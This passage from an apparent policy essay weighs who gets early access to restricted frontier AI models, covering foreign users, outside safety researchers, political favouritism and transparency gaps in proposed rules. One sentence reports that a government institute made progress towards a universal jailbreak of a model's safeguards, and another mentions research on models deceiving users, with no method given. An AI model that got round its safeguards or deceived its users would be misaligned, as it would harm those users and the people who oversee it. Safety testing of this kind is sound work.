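Foreign organisations may warrant more caution because American officials can't easily inspect or prosecute them, and another government might force them to hand over their access. But these reasons support checking each organisation, or each country's laws, more than banning foreigners in general. The ban also hurt Americans, since foreign maintainers write some of the software that American companies run, and Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to a model their employer had built.

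Reddy, writing from India in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, observes that the "voluntary" system shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within a few weeks, and treats this as a question of other countries' AI sovereignty. Foreign governments have an interest as testers as well as users, and Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with them. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before launch and made progress towards a universal jailbreak. If the framework excluded the institute, American officials would lose one of their most useful sources of evidence.

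Within the United States, the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Whether a hospital benefits will depend on money and staff, which the order doesn't guarantee. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws and decide which repairs come first. The clearinghouse could help volunteer maintainers more than access to another model would, because their main problem is the number of reports they already have.

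Independent safety researchers have a weaker claim to early access. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A university group that studies whether models deceive their users doesn't clearly serve either purpose. The developer's own staff, by contrast, can study the model from the day it finishes training and choose which results to publish.

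Anthropic's framework would help to some extent. It would require each covered developer to give at least one qualified outside evaluator access to its most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and the evaluator could publish criticism. This would mostly benefit established evaluation groups. A developer could reserve some early-access places for other researchers and let an outside panel fill them, which would make it harder for the developer to favour researchers friendly to it.

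### Concentrated power

Whoever chooses the users of a powerful model can reward friends and punish opponents. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. The president could also delay one company's model while allowing a competitor in which his family had invested to proceed. Both examples are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect either if the rules were secret.

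The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries about what officials could demand in return for approval. A laboratory that can't earn money from a model until the White House clears it has a strong reason to make concessions. Early concessions might be sensible, such as better security, but later ones might concern the model's output about the government.

There is some reason to suspect that politics played a part in the Fable case. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". Sexton asks whether officials would have reacted the same way to a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. But the administration also restricted OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Defense Department, and lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks. Even the Center for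 American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. The known facts are consistent with either a grudge or a hurried response to a security warning.

Companies can also play favourites when they decide who gets access. A developer can let one bank look for its own vulnerabilities early while a competing bank waits, or favour customers who buy the developer's other products. Voters can't remove a company's executives. The government at least answers to courts and elections, though secrecy weakens both checks.

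Some people prefer open release because nobody then decides who gets access. But it also gives criminals and hostile states the same capability. Preventing favouritism may justify this risk where defenders can repair weaknesses quickly, but not where the capability could help someone design a pathogen that nobody can treat.

Someone has to refuse some users access to the most dangerous capabilities, but that doesn't justify letting a president or a chief executive do so in secret. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override vote. Lawmakers could also have an agency decide which capabilities need restriction, developers admit users under published criteria, and an independent body hear appeals from those refused. An official or executive who wanted to favour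 an ally would then need help from at least one of the other organisations.

This would be slower than a phone call from the White House. Emergency powers could cover the rare case when a delay of days would matter, provided they expired unless a court renewed them. The Fable directive had no public expiry date, and the Commerce Department decided when to end it.

### What the public learns about a restricted model

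Transparency laws in California and the European Union mostly apply when a company releases a model to the public, so a company could give a model to selected partners for months before some of the legal duties began.

Anthropic's framework has a similar weakness. It would require a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, only for models deployed for general access. Mythos, which only approved users can get, would not need one. A separate risk report would have to cover Mythos and any substantially riskier models in internal use, but developers could publish that report as rarely as every six months. So a head start as long as Glasswing's nine weeks could begin and end between two reports.

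Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a system card as soon as anyone outside the company uses a model. They could also require a list of the organisations with access, which neither the system card nor the risk report in Anthropic's proposal has to include. Some defenders would object that publishing their names makes them targets, so a regulator could keep the names confidential and publish totals by country, sector and size. The totals would still show whether hospitals and small software projects were getting access or whether most places were going to large American companies.
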